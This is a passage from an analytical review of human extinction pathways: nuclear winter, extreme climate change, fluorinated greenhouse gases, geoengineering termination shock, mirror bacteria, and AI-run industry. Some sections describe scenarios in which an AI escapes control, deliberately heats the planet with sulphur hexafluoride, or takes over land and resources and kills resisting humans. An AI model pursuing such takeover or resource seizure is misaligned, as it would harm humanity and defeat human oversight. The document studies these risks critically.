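Jehn's review draws on work by the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a research group that studies "resilient foods", which people could still produce if ordinary farming failed. Some need little new technology, such as seaweed, crops moved to warmer regions and vegetables grown in simple greenhouses. Others are more industrial, such as protein from microbes grown in tanks.

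*Food system adaptation and maintaining trade could mitigate global famine* (Rivers, Hinge and colleagues, 2024) modelled the 150 Tg case with and without trade. According to Jehn, it found that rapid adaptation, continued trade and food aid could prevent many, perhaps all, of the famine deaths. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* found that resilient foods could also provide a balanced diet, though its estimates depend on how much industry, energy and trade would survive.

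So for the same amount of soot, published estimates of deaths from hunger range from over 5 billion to possibly none. Jehn thinks that no physical limit or lack of technology would prevent people from producing enough food, and that the main obstacles are trade, distribution and cooperation. Even if people could overcome these obstacles, there is good reason to doubt that they would. *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* (Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues, 2025) describes the food trade as resilient to small shocks but vulnerable to large ones. In 2007 and 2008, countries restricted rice exports during a far smaller crisis. Hardly anyone has studied how trade could continue after a nuclear war.

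These doubts matter more for the death toll than for the risk of extinction. Feeding 8 billion people through a nuclear winter would take worldwide cooperation, but a few million people could survive if one country managed to feed itself.

### Where would people survive?

Australia and New Zealand are the most promising places for survival. The wars that the National Academies proposed for future study all take place in the Northern Hemisphere. Soot would reach the south within weeks, but in simulations by Xia and colleagues, Australian wheat yields fell only a little or even rose, because the cooling brought temperatures closer to what wheat needs. With 150 Tg of soot, most other countries had too little food to keep their people alive, even if they shared it equally.

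New Zealand could feed itself partly with frost-tolerant crops. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* examined this for nuclear winters of several levels of severity. It assumed that all trade had ended, even with Australia, and ignored food already waiting for export, mostly milk powder and frozen meat. If 99% of the country's roughly 5 million people died, about 50,000 would remain, still more than the highest estimate of a minimum viable population.

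Neither country would be entirely safe. Refugees might arrive in large numbers, and an enemy might attack Australia because it hosts military facilities that support the United States. Jehn also cites research on how much island nations depend on imported fuel and medicine. Shortages would cause many deaths, but people farmed in both countries before either had tractors or antibiotics.

Survival wouldn't depend on these two countries alone. India lost about 65% of its food in the 150 Tg case, compared with about 99% in China, Russia and the United States. Stored food would help too. Jehn cites an estimate that the world's stores would last for about three-quarters of a year. If only a tenth of the population had access to them and the food stayed edible, they would last more than seven years, which is beyond the worst of the cold.

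This is why RAND, ÓhÉigeartaigh and others expect survivors. Extinction would require the cold to leave no region where a few thousand people could find food, and none of these simulations comes close to that.

### What could still kill the survivors?

The models cover only the first 15 to 20 years, and most leave out the effects on society. A war would destroy much of the world's industry, and survivors would have to farm without it. Jehn cites research that losing fertiliser, pesticides and other supplies could cut harvests by up to 70%, partly in addition to the damage from the cold. A 2026 study in the same review found that the ground would freeze deeply enough to disrupt drinking water across much of the Northern Hemisphere. People who already live without modern farming and piped water would lose the least from these disruptions.

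Survivors might also fight each other. In the National Academies' scenarios, each country uses only half of its warheads, so governments that survived the first war could still have enough for a second. But this danger would shrink as societies collapsed, because people who could no longer maintain missiles or ships couldn't easily attack anyone on another continent.

RAND warned that the survivors of a nuclear war would be less able to respond to a second catastrophe. ÓhÉigeartaigh gives the example of an asteroid that people could have deflected before the war but not after it. But the chance of an asteroid more than a kilometre wide hitting the Earth in the next century is only about 1 in 120,000. A pandemic is more plausible, though the collapse of air travel would slow its spread. ÓhÉigeartaigh considers total extinction "a very high bar" even for several disasters together.

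The damage to nature is harder to assess. Jehn knows of little modern research on how a nuclear war would affect ecosystems, and cites one study suggesting that many species would die out. The oceans might also shift to a different state that lasts long after the soot has gone. These results are reasons to be less confident about the distant future than about the first ten years, though neither implies that people would have nothing to eat.

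The risk of extinction would rise most if the AI kept acting after the war, because it could predict where many of the survivors would be, such as New Zealand. But it would need machines that had survived the war and could run without people, and an AI with such machines would have had less destructive ways to attack. Nuclear war therefore makes more sense as an AI's mistake than as part of a long-term plan.

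### How likely is extinction after a nuclear war?

The best-known figures, from Ord and the forecasting tournament, combine two probabilities: that a nuclear war happens, and that it then kills everyone. The second can be found by dividing by the first, but estimates of the first differ enormously. If the chance of a major nuclear war this century is 10%, Ord's figure of 1 in 1,000 implies a 1% chance that the war would end humanity's prospects, but if the chance of war is 50%, it implies 0.2%. Ord's estimate also includes a collapse from which people never recover, so the chance of extinction alone should be lower.

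The superforecasters avoid this problem because they also forecast nuclear catastrophes and expected only about 2% of them to end in extinction. All of these numbers are judgements, and none comes from a model of the whole path from nuclear explosions to extinction. ÓhÉigeartaigh explains that it is hard to do better because nothing like this has ever happened and the result would depend on how several disasters interacted.

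The extinction risk that AI adds through nuclear war is the increase in the chance of war multiplied by the chance that such a war causes extinction. If AI raised the chance of a major nuclear war this century from 10% to 15%, and such a war had a 2% chance of causing extinction, AI would add 0.1 percentage points to the risk of extinction. It would also add five percentage points to the risk of a war that could kill billions of people, which is a much stronger reason to keep AI out of nuclear decisions.

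## Could deliberate heating or engineered organisms make the planet uninhabitable?

The cold after a nuclear war would ease within about ten years, but some industrial gases would heat the planet for thousands of years, and a new organism could spread for as long as it found something to live on. Survivors couldn't simply wait out the heat or the organism. But either could cause extinction only if it ruined every place where people could live.

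### What would extreme climate change do?

People cool themselves by sweating, which works only if the sweat evaporates. Researchers therefore measure dangerous heat by the wet-bulb temperature, which is the reading of a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth and reflects both heat and humidity. At a wet-bulb temperature of about 35°C, even a healthy person resting in the shade would overheat within hours. Laboratory tests suggest the limit is lower for many people.

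*Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) uses a simpler measure, average annual temperature. About 30 million people now live where it exceeds 29°C, mainly in the Sahara and on the Gulf coast. In a scenario with fairly high emissions and population growth, about 2 billion people would live in such places by 2070. In the four main maize-producing regions, the yearly chance of losing more than a tenth of the crop rises from 7% with 2°C of global warming to 86% with 4°C.

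These figures are for the places where people live and farm now. People have long lived most densely where the yearly average temperature is around 13°C, and a place that now averages −10°C could warm by 20°C and still be cooler than that. Having to move to such places would be a disaster for most people, because northern soils are often poor and billions could not all go. But humans would go extinct only if not even a few thousand people managed to move there.

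The distant past also suggests that a much hotter planet would have refuges. In the worst scenarios of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, temperatures would return to levels last seen about 50 million years ago. Mammals, including early primates, lived in that climate, though they had far longer to adapt. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill consider the direct risk of extinction from climate change very low.

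### Are the worst cases under-studied?

Kemp and colleagues call the possibility of extinction "dangerously underexplored", though they don't claim that it is likely. Studies that counted the temperatures mentioned in IPCC reports found that warming of 3°C or more is covered less than its likelihood warrants. Yet the trajectory that Kemp and colleagues describe would warm the world by 2.1 to 3.9°C by 2100.

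The planet could also warm more than expected. Climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, is probably about 3°C, but Kemp and colleagues cite an 18% chance that it exceeds 4.5°C. One simulation suggests that the low clouds that shade parts of the ocean could break up if carbon dioxide reached about 1,300 parts per million, roughly three times today's level. Losing these clouds would add about 8°C of warming, though the researchers acknowledged substantial uncertainties.

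Kemp and colleagues worry at least as much about indirect harm. Failed harvests, wars and financial crises could happen together and make each other worse. A damaged climate could also prevent people from recovering after another disaster, such as a nuclear war.

In *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022) replied that science already concentrates too much on extreme cases. The highest-emission scenarios, which they say experts now widely consider implausible, account for about half of scenario mentions in the IPCC's recent reports on climate impacts. The projection of 2 billion people in extreme heat also depends on a scenario they reject, in which the world has no climate policy and still relies heavily on coal in 2100. In the high-end scenario they consider more plausible, the world warms by 2.1 to 3.5°C and loses 2%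 to 15% of its economic output in 2100, but most countries still become richer.

*Reply to Burgess et al* (2022), by Kemp, Xu and colleagues on the *Climate Endgame* team, concedes that the highest emissions look unlikely but argues that a more sensitive climate or a longer period of emissions could produce the same temperatures. As an illustration, it lists five stages at which catastrophe could arise: emissions, the climate's response, the impacts, the fragility of societies, and people's reactions. If each stage had a 99% chance of going well, the chance of all five going well would be 0.99⁵, or about 95%, leaving about a 5% chance of catastrophe.

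This shows how small risks add up, but the 99% is an assumption, and the result is a chance of catastrophe rather than extinction. *Climate Endgame* defines catastrophe as losing a quarter of the world's population. Kemp and colleagues make a good case for more research, but a lack of research isn't evidence that extinction is likely, and the known effects of heat would leave cooler regions habitable.

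AI has a minor part in this route, since RAND expected people to survive even if an AI sped up ordinary warming.

### Why do some industrial gases worry RAND?

RAND reached a different conclusion about greenhouse gases much stronger than carbon dioxide. Much of the infrared radiation from the Earth's surface escapes to space at wavelengths of 8 to 12 micrometres, which the natural atmosphere hardly absorbs. Several fluorine-containing gases absorb strongly in this range (Schwieterman, Fauchez and colleagues, 2024, *Artificial Greenhouse Gases as Exoplanet Technosignatures*). Adding them lets less heat escape, so the planet warms until it again gives off as much energy as it receives from the Sun.

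Scientists call the initial imbalance radiative forcing and measure it in watts per square metre. Carbon dioxide already absorbs nearly all the radiation at many of the wavelengths it affects, so each extra tonne adds less forcing than the one before. The fluorinated gases are still so rare that each extra tonne adds nearly as much forcing as the first.

The best-known example is sulphur hexafluoride, an insulating gas in electrical equipment. Hodnebrog, Aamaas and colleagues (2020) calculate in *Updated Global Warming Potentials and Radiative Efficiencies of Halocarbons* that a tonne of it traps as much heat over a century as 26,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

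The standard estimate of the gas's lifetime is also long, at 3,200 years, although two newer studies put it at about 1,300 and 850 years. The difference hardly affects this century's warming, but it changes how long survivors would have to endure the heat. After 1,000 years, about 73% of the gas would remain on the longest estimate and about 31% on the shortest.

### Would a few hundred million tonnes be enough?

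Vermeer's estimate of a few hundred million tonnes is less, he notes in Scientific American, than the mass of plastic people make each year. A simple equation gives a rough check on whether that much gas would make the whole Earth uninhabitable:

ΔT = λ × E × C

ΔT is the eventual warming, C is the concentration of the gas in parts per billion, E is the forcing from each part per billion, and λ is the warming from each watt per square metre of forcing.

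If 300 million tonnes of sulphur hexafluoride were spread evenly through the atmosphere, its concentration would reach about 11.6 parts per billion, roughly 1,000 times today's. Hodnebrog and colleagues give E as 0.57 watts per square metre per part per billion, so the forcing would be about 6.6 watts per square metre. With their value for λ of 0.88°C per watt per square metre, the planet would eventually warm by about 5.8°C, on top of the warming that has already happened.

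That would be a catastrophe, but it would fall well short of making the whole Earth uninhabitable. Using a different gas wouldn't change this, because sulphur hexafluoride adds more forcing per tonne than any of the other 39 gases in Hodnebrog and colleagues' main table.

The equation also assumes that doubling the amount of gas doubles the forcing, which is true only at low concentrations. At one part per million, it gives an impossible forcing of 570 watts per square metre, more than twice the sunlight that the Earth absorbs. The gas's effect actually levels off as it blocks nearly all of the radiation at the wavelengths it absorbs.

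Saturation would already matter at 11.6 parts per billion. Sulphur hexafluoride absorbs mostly in one narrow band, where a rough calculation from its measured absorption strength gives an optical depth of about 3. At that depth the gas would block about 95% of the radiation in the band, but the simple equation treats it as blocking three times as much. The error is smaller than threefold because the edges of the band would go on absorbing more, but saturation could still cut the 5.8°C by about half.

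The warming could be greater because the climate's response is uncertain. Over the IPCC's likely range of climate sensitivity, it would be about 4 to 7°C before any correction for saturation. Sensitivity may also increase on a hotter planet, and the breakup of low clouds could add the further 8°C. Nobody can test these values, because the climate has not been in such a state since long before humans existed.

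In a paper about detecting technology on other planets, *Fully fluorinated non-carbon compounds NF3 and SF6 as ideal technosignature gases*, Seager and colleagues (2023) say that around one part per million of such gases would have a catastrophic greenhouse effect on Earth. That is nearly 90 times the concentration in this example. Neither they nor Schwieterman and colleagues simulated the Earth's climate at these levels, so the comparison doesn't establish what concentration would make the planet uninhabitable.

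RAND's figure is therefore large enough for a severe global catastrophe, but basic physics doesn't support the claim that it is enough for extinction. Extinction would take an unusually sensitive climate, the loss of the clouds or something else the simple equation leaves out. The underlying worry is still reasonable, because these gases are strong and last long enough to harm people everywhere.

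### What would AI add to deliberate heating?

The comparison with plastic makes the task sound easier than it is. *Repurposing of F-gases* puts worldwide emissions of sulphur hexafluoride at about 9,000 tonnes in 2018. At that rate, emitting 300 million tonnes would take about 33,000 years. Doing it in ten years would require annual emissions more than 3,000 times the 2018 level.

An AI could hardly hide such a project from scientists, because a long-lived gas builds up in the atmosphere, where anyone can sample it. Scientists estimated the 2018 emissions from measurements of the air, and from the same measurements they detected a rise of only 1,700 tonnes a year since 2008.

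Deliberate heating is therefore more plausible after humans have lost control of AI than as a way of causing that loss. Laboratory measurements show that the gases trap heat, but the case for AI using them rests only on reasoning about what a hostile system might do.

The UN climate convention already requires countries to report emissions of several of these gases, and a 2016 agreement controls a related group, the hydrofluorocarbons. Reporting wouldn't stop a determined attacker, but it gives inspectors figures to compare with measurements of the air.

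### What if solar geoengineering suddenly stopped?

People might also cause dangerous warming while trying to prevent it. Stratospheric aerosol injection is a proposal to cool the planet by spreading reflective particles high in the atmosphere, as large volcanic eruptions do. Carnegie Endowment's *Geoengineering* (2025) says this could lower temperatures quickly but might considerably damage regional climates.

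In *A Fate Worse Than Warming?*, Tang and Kemp (2021) found no known way that adding particles to the stratosphere to cool the planet could directly cause a global catastrophe, though they couldn't rule out an unforeseen effect on ecosystems. Their greatest concern is termination shock, the rapid warming that would follow if people stopped replacing the particles while greenhouse gas levels remained high. Half the particles would be gone after about eight months, and only an eighth would remain after two years. Warming that would otherwise have taken many decades could then occur within several years.

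The danger depends on how much warming the particles had been masking. Tang and Kemp cite a proposed threshold for termination shock of 0.3°C of warming per decade, which corresponds to about 0.6°C of masked warming. Stopping a system that masked several degrees would be far more dangerous. Farmers and wild species would have little time to adapt, and governments would have only a few months to restart the system before the warming began.

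A disaster big enough to stop a geoengineering system could also prevent governments from restarting it. After a nuclear war, soot and the system's remaining particles would cool the planet at first, but it would overheat once both had gone. Tang and Kemp call this sequence "global frost followed by global furnace", and they found no study that had simulated the combination. They also cite a modelled estimate of 0.9% per year for the chance of an inadvertent nuclear war between the United States and Russia. If that rate were right and stayed constant, the chance over 50 years would be about 36%, and a geoengineering system might have to run for at least that long.

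Critics think the danger of termination shock is exaggerated because countries would have strong reasons to restart the system, a few months to do it, and enough money even after losing most of their income. Tang and Kemp reply that governments don't reliably do what is obviously worthwhile. They note that during the COVID-19 pandemic, an extra 3 billion vaccine doses would have cost at most $120 billion and brought benefits of about $17.4 trillion, yet production remained too low.

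The reply is fair, but termination shock still isn't a likely cause of extinction. Ending the particle injections would expose the warming that greenhouse gases had already made inevitable, without adding much to it. If people could survive somewhere at that temperature, the main new danger would be the speed of the change. Such rapid warming could kill many more people, especially just after another disaster, but it wouldn't eliminate the cooler refuges.

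Operators would have to adjust the particles constantly in response to many measurements, and Tang and Kemp suggest that they might use an AI system to do it. People might not understand the AI's decisions, it might draw the wrong conclusions from incomplete data, and hackers might attack it. These weaknesses are plausible, but no planet-wide system of this kind exists, so there is no evidence of how an AI would run one.

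### Why did biologists warn about mirror bacteria?

Unlike heat, an engineered organism could damage the habitat by infecting the things that live there. The most far-reaching proposal concerns mirror bacteria. Many of life's molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Known organisms build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids, and their DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use right-handed amino acids and left-handed sugars instead.

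In 2024, Kate Adamala and other leading biologists called for a halt to research that aims to create mirror bacteria. They fear that other organisms might not recognise these bacteria. Immune systems detect and destroy bacteria partly with molecules that fit particular shapes, and a molecule that fits an ordinary bacterium may not fit its mirror image, just as a left glove doesn't fit a right hand. Many of the viruses and microbes that limit the growth of ordinary bacteria depend on the same kind of fit, so they might not limit mirror bacteria.

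People, animals and plants all share this weakness. Ordinary diseases don't infect both people and wheat, but mirror bacteria might harm both, along with livestock and wild plants, which is why the group warned of a risk "of unprecedented scope and scale". Isolation would also protect people less, because the bacteria might live in soil and water.

Of the threats proposed so far from engineered biology, mirror bacteria come closest to one that could reach everyone, but a great deal would have to go wrong. The bacteria would have to find enough food, and much of what is available has the wrong handedness for them, although some nutrients have none. They would have to grow fast enough inside their hosts to cause serious disease, even though they might escape only some of the hosts' defences. They would also have to spread through climates as different as deserts and the Arctic.

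Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, and the scientists who issued the warning thought doing so was probably at least ten years away. Their evidence therefore comes from existing knowledge of immunity, ecology and chemistry. This evidence justifies caution, since an escaped organism might be impossible to recall, but it isn't enough to estimate the probability of extinction. The *Lancet* commission gave much the same reason in 2026 for leaving mirror life off its list of threats.

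ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a finding that infectious disease contributed to 3.7% of known species extinctions between 1500 and 2008. Disease can help finish off a species, but humans are much more numerous and widespread than most species that have disappeared. Mirror bacteria might be an exception, since no species has ever faced anything like them.

### How have scientists and governments responded?

The 2024 warning appealed to researchers and their funders, and it had no legal force. In 2025, UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee went further and recommended a precautionary moratorium on creating mirror cells, though this doesn't bind governments either.

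Much of the debate has been about which research to restrict. Chemists already make individual mirror molecules, some of which could become useful medicines because the body breaks them down slowly. These molecules can't reproduce, and the scientists who issued the warning did not want to stop work on them. It is harder to decide when to restrict research that has legitimate uses but would also bring a complete mirror cell closer. Restricting it too early would block useful medicines, but a ban only on finished cells might come too late.

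ÓhÉigeartaigh describes a general concern that AI could advance the life sciences faster than people learn to understand and govern them, which might make mirror bacteria possible sooner. This is plausible given how much AI now contributes to research, but the argument is about science in general and comes with no estimate of how many years AI would save. A moratorium would apply to laboratories whether or not their staff used AI, so it would be useful in either case.

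### Could the loss of species be enough?

Human activity is already destroying wildlife through farming, pollution, hunting and climate change. Some writers treat this loss as a threat to human survival, because people depend on living things for food, clean water and fertile soil. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a major review by the economist Partha Dasgupta that describes this dependence in detail. The review gives good reason to expect serious harm, but it doesn't set out a direct path to human extinction.

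The ecologists Peter Kareiva and Valerie Carranza found "growing scepticism" about the evidence for a path from ecological collapse to human extinction. They argued that civilisation would survive unless something very unlikely happened, such as the loss of 90% of biodiversity. One reason is that wheat, rice and maize don't need insects to pollinate them, so a collapse of bee populations would take away many fruits and vegetables but leave most of the world's calories. People would be poorer and less healthy, and many might die, but a few thousand could still feed themselves.

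That argument is weaker if several kinds of damage happen together. Kemp, in *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction*, asks whether all ecological threats combined could cause extinction even if climate change alone might not. Ord thinks environmental damage could create dangers that nobody has yet identified. ÓhÉigeartaigh mentions hormone-disrupting chemicals as one candidate. They may reduce fertility, which could in principle end humanity without killing anyone, but he considers it premature to call them an extinction threat.

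The evidence that species are disappearing is therefore much stronger than the evidence that their loss could kill every human, and the evidence for a distinctive role for AI is weaker still. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes a scenario in which a highly capable AI changes the environment on a huge scale because it is indifferent to human survival. Wildlife would disappear too, but the changes to land, air or climate would kill people whether or not other species went first.

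## Could AI-run industry destroy the human habitat as a side effect?

Machines don't eat or breathe, and they can work at temperatures that would kill a person. If they ran an economy that no longer needed people, they could expand until people didn't have enough farmland, clean air or cool land to survive, without anyone intending it. Humans have done something similar to other species, clearing forests for farms without meaning to harm most of the animals that lived there. Rollo notes in *Growth Mania and the AI Extinction Threat* that people and their livestock now make up 95% of the mass of all mammals on Earth.

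Writers who expect machines to destroy the human habitat as a side effect disagree about how it would begin. Some imagine a single superintelligence that has taken over the world, while others think ordinary competition between companies would be enough.

### A superintelligence that builds without limit

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make the best-known case for an AI takeover in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They start from the claim that people who build superhuman AI will lose control of it by default, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs don't care about people at all and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect".

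As in Torres's argument, an AI with almost any goal would want more energy and material, so it would keep building. It would leave people enough to live on only if it cared about them or found them useful. In the book's online *Resources for Chapter 5*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI is unlikely to care about people even slightly, and that people are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem.

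Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, adds that living things are a source of energy. Soares recalls, without having checked the figure for years, that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as collecting a day's sunlight on the same area. If that is right, solar panels on the same ground would collect as much energy in ten days, so the land would be worth far more to a machine industry than the plants and animals on it.

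Most of the uncertainty in this version is about the takeover. An AI that already ruled the world and wanted to expand without limit could certainly ruin the human habitat, unless it had some reason to hold back.

### Companies that stop needing people

Critch and Tsimerman tell a story of unintentional omnicide without an AI takeover. It begins in 2026, with language models handling business correspondence. Humanoid robots become common from 2027, and people befriend them, argue about their rights and eventually grant them legal personhood. In 2030, fleets of unionised robots join the workforce and soon outperform humans at almost everything. They become the main producers and consumers, and then the majority of voters.

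After that, in more and more regions, covering fields with solar panels and other equipment for machines becomes more profitable than farming them. Food runs short, and in some places the air or water becomes toxic to people. The humans protest, but they have no money or votes. Machines kill those who turn to violence, "as pests", so even this story includes some deliberate killing. Most of the remaining people die of hunger or other effects of the machine economy within a few years of the end of farming.

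Farmland stays in use mostly because the people who need food have money. If they lost it, farming could be unprofitable even while they starved. At very rough current prices, a hectare of wheat yields about 3.5 tonnes of grain a year, worth perhaps $800, while a hectare of solar panels yields about a gigawatt-hour of electricity, worth perhaps $40,000. Farms survive because the world needs only so much solar power, and because hungry people would bid up the price of grain if it ran short. The hectare of wheat could feed about 15 people, who would each have to spend about $2,700 a year on grain to outbid the solar panels. People could afford that on decent wages, but not if their wages had fallen to nothing.

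This mechanism could starve billions, but it would be unlikely to kill everyone. The highest published estimate of a minimum viable population is 44,000 people. At 15 people per hectare, they would need about 30 square kilometres of good land, roughly half the area of Manhattan. People who grow their own food don't have to outbid anyone for it, as long as nobody takes their land. To cause extinction, the machine economy would have to occupy or poison almost every place where a group like this could live.

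### Critch's forecast

Critch (2024), in *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, gives humanity about a 15% chance of surviving the development of AI. He puts the chance of extinction after a loss of control over one of the first artificial general intelligences (AGIs), systems able to do essentially all human work, at 35%. He assigns a further 50% to what he calls industrial dehumanisation, in which people gradually hand the Earth over to machines and the last humans die between 2040 and 2050.

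The two figures don't overlap, so the 50% falls entirely within the 65% of futures in which people survive the arrival of AGI. Critch's estimates therefore imply that those survivors have only a 23% chance of surviving what comes next. The 50% covers pollution, resource depletion and armed conflict, and he doesn't say how much each contributes, so it isn't a forecast of ecological collapse alone.

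In his account, the machines could be perfectly obedient. He expects 1% to 10% of people to accept the replacement of humanity by AI, an attitude he calls successionism, and to grow more powerful as the economy turns away from human needs. He thinks more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, already feel this way. He bases this on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, which is weaker evidence than a survey. Because he expects successionists to gain power, he doesn't expect better control of AI to solve the problem, since an obedient machine will still cover a field with solar panels if its owner wants that.

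In the discussion of *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, one reader doubts that industry would have time to kill anyone, because technology advanced enough to replace the whole human workforce could also kill everyone quickly, by accident or on purpose. Critch agrees about extinctions completed within a decade, but his forecast runs to 2050. His slow route therefore depends on a long period in which AI is powerful enough to run the economy without causing a faster extinction.

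### How far does "gradual disempowerment" reach toward extinction?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives the most detailed account of how people might lose their place in the economy. It starts from the fact that the economy currently depends on people. Wages make up about 60% of American national income, and consumer spending about 70%. Companies make what people want because people do the work and spend the money. If AI did the work instead, companies would have less reason to serve people.

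Kulveit and colleagues describe two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people might be richer than today, through investments or state payments, but have less and less say over the economy. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in a world that looks wealthy. AI systems might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or companies might stop maintaining the supply chains for human goods because selling to machines is more profitable.

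The decline would spread beyond the economy. A state funded by taxes on AI companies would depend less on its citizens, as some oil-rich states do now, and with automated police and soldiers it would have less to fear from them. If citizens then relied on the state for income, the state would also gain power over them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the institutions people might use to protect themselves would all weaken at the same time.

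All this supports the claim that people could be permanently disempowered, which they count as an existential catastrophe. They say much less about extinction, writing only that disempowerment "could plausibly lead to human extinction or similar outcomes", because it would be global and permanent and because people need substantial resources to flourish. They don't explain how the last survivors would die, and they give no probability of their own. They even compare disempowered people to cattle on an industrial farm, where the owners feed and house the animals.

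Chin turns the same scenario into a risk pathway that ends with people unable to afford basic survival needs. That could kill a great many people, but both accounts end well short of human extinction.

### How much heat could a machine economy produce?

Waste heat is the simplest way for industry to reach people everywhere. Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat, however clean its source. Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts, and the Earth's surface covers 5.1 × 10¹⁴ square metres, so the average is:

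2 × 10¹³ W ÷ 5.1 × 10¹⁴ m² ≈ 0.04 W/m²

This is tiny compared with the roughly 240 W/m² of sunlight that the planet absorbs. But if energy use rose a hundredfold, waste heat would reach about 4 W/m², close to the radiative forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide, which would eventually warm the planet by about 3°C. The table shows how long various increases would take if energy use grew by 2% a year (roughly its recent rate), grew by 10% a year, or doubled every year.

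| Energy use compared with today | Waste heat | At 2% a year | At 10% a year | Doubling every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 4 W/m² | 233 years | 48 years | 6.6 years |
| 1,000 times | 39 W/m² | 349 years | 72 years | 10 years |
| 6,000 times | 235 W/m² | 439 years | 91 years | 12.6 years |

A hundredfold rise would be a climate disaster but would leave cool places to live. At 1,000 times, the planet would warm by about 10°C even if the climate had no feedbacks. With the climate response used in the earlier calculation about industrial gases, it would warm by 34°C, though nobody knows whether that value holds so far outside normal conditions. At 6,000 times, the heat from machines would nearly match the heat from the Sun, and the world would be almost 50°C hotter even without feedbacks. The last places cool enough for people would disappear somewhere in this range.

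The oceans would delay the warming only briefly. One year of extra heat at 39 W/m² could warm the top 100 metres of the sea by about 3°C.

At present growth rates, waste heat is a problem for future centuries. If output doubled every year, the exact threshold for extinction would hardly matter, because going from 100 to 6,000 times today's energy use would take only six more years. The danger depends on growth that fast, which would require factories and power stations to double in number every year, as well as replace any that wear out.

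The calculation also assumes that the energy is new to the Earth's surface, as energy from nuclear reactors or fossil fuels is. Solar panels add much less heat because they mostly use sunlight that the ground would have absorbed anyway. However, panels averaging 40 watts per square metre would have to cover about a third of the Earth's land to supply 100 times today's energy. An industry that grew this much on Earth would have to heat the planet, cover much of its land with panels, or build at sea.

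Waste heat, unlike the heating from a long-lived greenhouse gas, would stop when the machines stopped. The planet would then begin to cool, so any survivors would only have to outlast the industry. Extinction by this route would require the industry to keep running and growing after the planet had become too hot for people.

### Would people let it happen?

The obvious objection is that people would notice the damage and stop it. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues, among others, for describing a society that slides towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition". Their scenario includes feedbacks that make things worse but none that counteract them. Jedlička borrows a historian of warfare's metaphor that a new technology opens a door, but people still decide whether to walk through it.

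Such resistance may already be starting. Rollo, a city council member in Bloomington, Indiana, reports that in June 2026 the city became the first to adopt a resolution for a moratorium on AGI. This shows that people may object long before anyone is hungry, although a city resolution can't stop a global industry.

Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance and give reasons to expect it to fail. Companies that profit from AI can spend the money on lobbying. A country that limits AI may fall behind countries that don't. A government with advanced surveillance might predict and prevent unrest. They suggest taxes on AI revenue, mandatory human oversight and international coordination, but expect limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps.

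The outcome probably depends on when people act. One reader of Critch's post argues that people who strongly oppose extinction hold most economic and political power, so the hard part would be agreeing that extinction was coming. They do hold that power today, but in Critch and Tsimerman's story, people protest only after losing their incomes and their voting majority, when it is too late. Someone who believes that story has to explain why a majority would give up so much power before it noticed. But Jedlička doesn't show that resistance would succeed, only that more futures are possible than the gradual scenarios allow, including serious conflict.

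Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, thinks people are unlikely to die passively from industrial expansion, because they would fight desperately if they saw the oceans were about to boil. Either they would defeat the AI early, or it would exterminate them to remove the threat. He therefore puts the chance that a superintelligence kills between 1% and 99% of humanity at only 8%. He puts the chance of outright extinction, or of a tiny remnant kept as if in a zoo, at 29%.

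If Levin is right, much of the risk that others assign to side effects should be counted as risk of deliberate killing, and the total risk may be no smaller. The argument is more convincing for sudden, visible destruction than for pollution that builds up over decades, because with slow pollution there may never be a moment when fighting back is clearly worthwhile.

### Would the machines run out of room or materials?

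Some critics of economic growth expect physical limits to stop AI. Rollo mentions one writer's hope that shortages will halt the technology industry before it does its worst damage. A reader of Rollo's article once hoped that a shortage of cheap energy would do this, but now thinks AI is moving too fast and that technology companies will get first claim on whatever is left.

Industry is far from the limits on energy, since the planet absorbs sunlight at about 6,000 times the rate at which people use energy. Materials would slow an expansion more. At roughly 10 kg per square metre, solar panels covering a third of the land would weigh about 500 billion tonnes, or around five years' worth of all the materials that people now mine, fell and harvest. Mines and smelters take years to build, which is a good reason to doubt that industry could double every year from the start.

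But slower growth would only postpone the problem. At 10% a year, which China's economy sustained for about three decades, the hundredfold rise would take 48 years. Physical limits could give people time to act, but they don't guarantee that industry would stop growing before it ruined the human habitat.

### Would it cost much to spare people?

Another hope is that industry would move into space, where there is far more energy and nobody to displace. Yudkowsky (2024) replies in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that Earth would still not be safe. An AI that wanted all the Sun's energy might surround the Sun with collectors, and Earth would lose its sunlight unless the AI left a gap for it.

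By leaving the gap, the AI would give up less than a billionth of its energy, because Earth covers only about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the sky as seen from the Sun. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion, for $77, which Arnault could easily afford but would still refuse to give.

Redwood Research starts from a similar number and reaches a much more hopeful conclusion. Keeping people alive would probably delay an AI's expansion by less than a month and reduce the resources it could eventually reach by well under a billionth, so even a very weak wish to keep people alive could be enough. Redwood Research guesses that there is an 85% chance such a wish would exist, and about a 20% chance that it would still fail to protect people. Together, these estimates give roughly a 70% chance that the wish exists and works.

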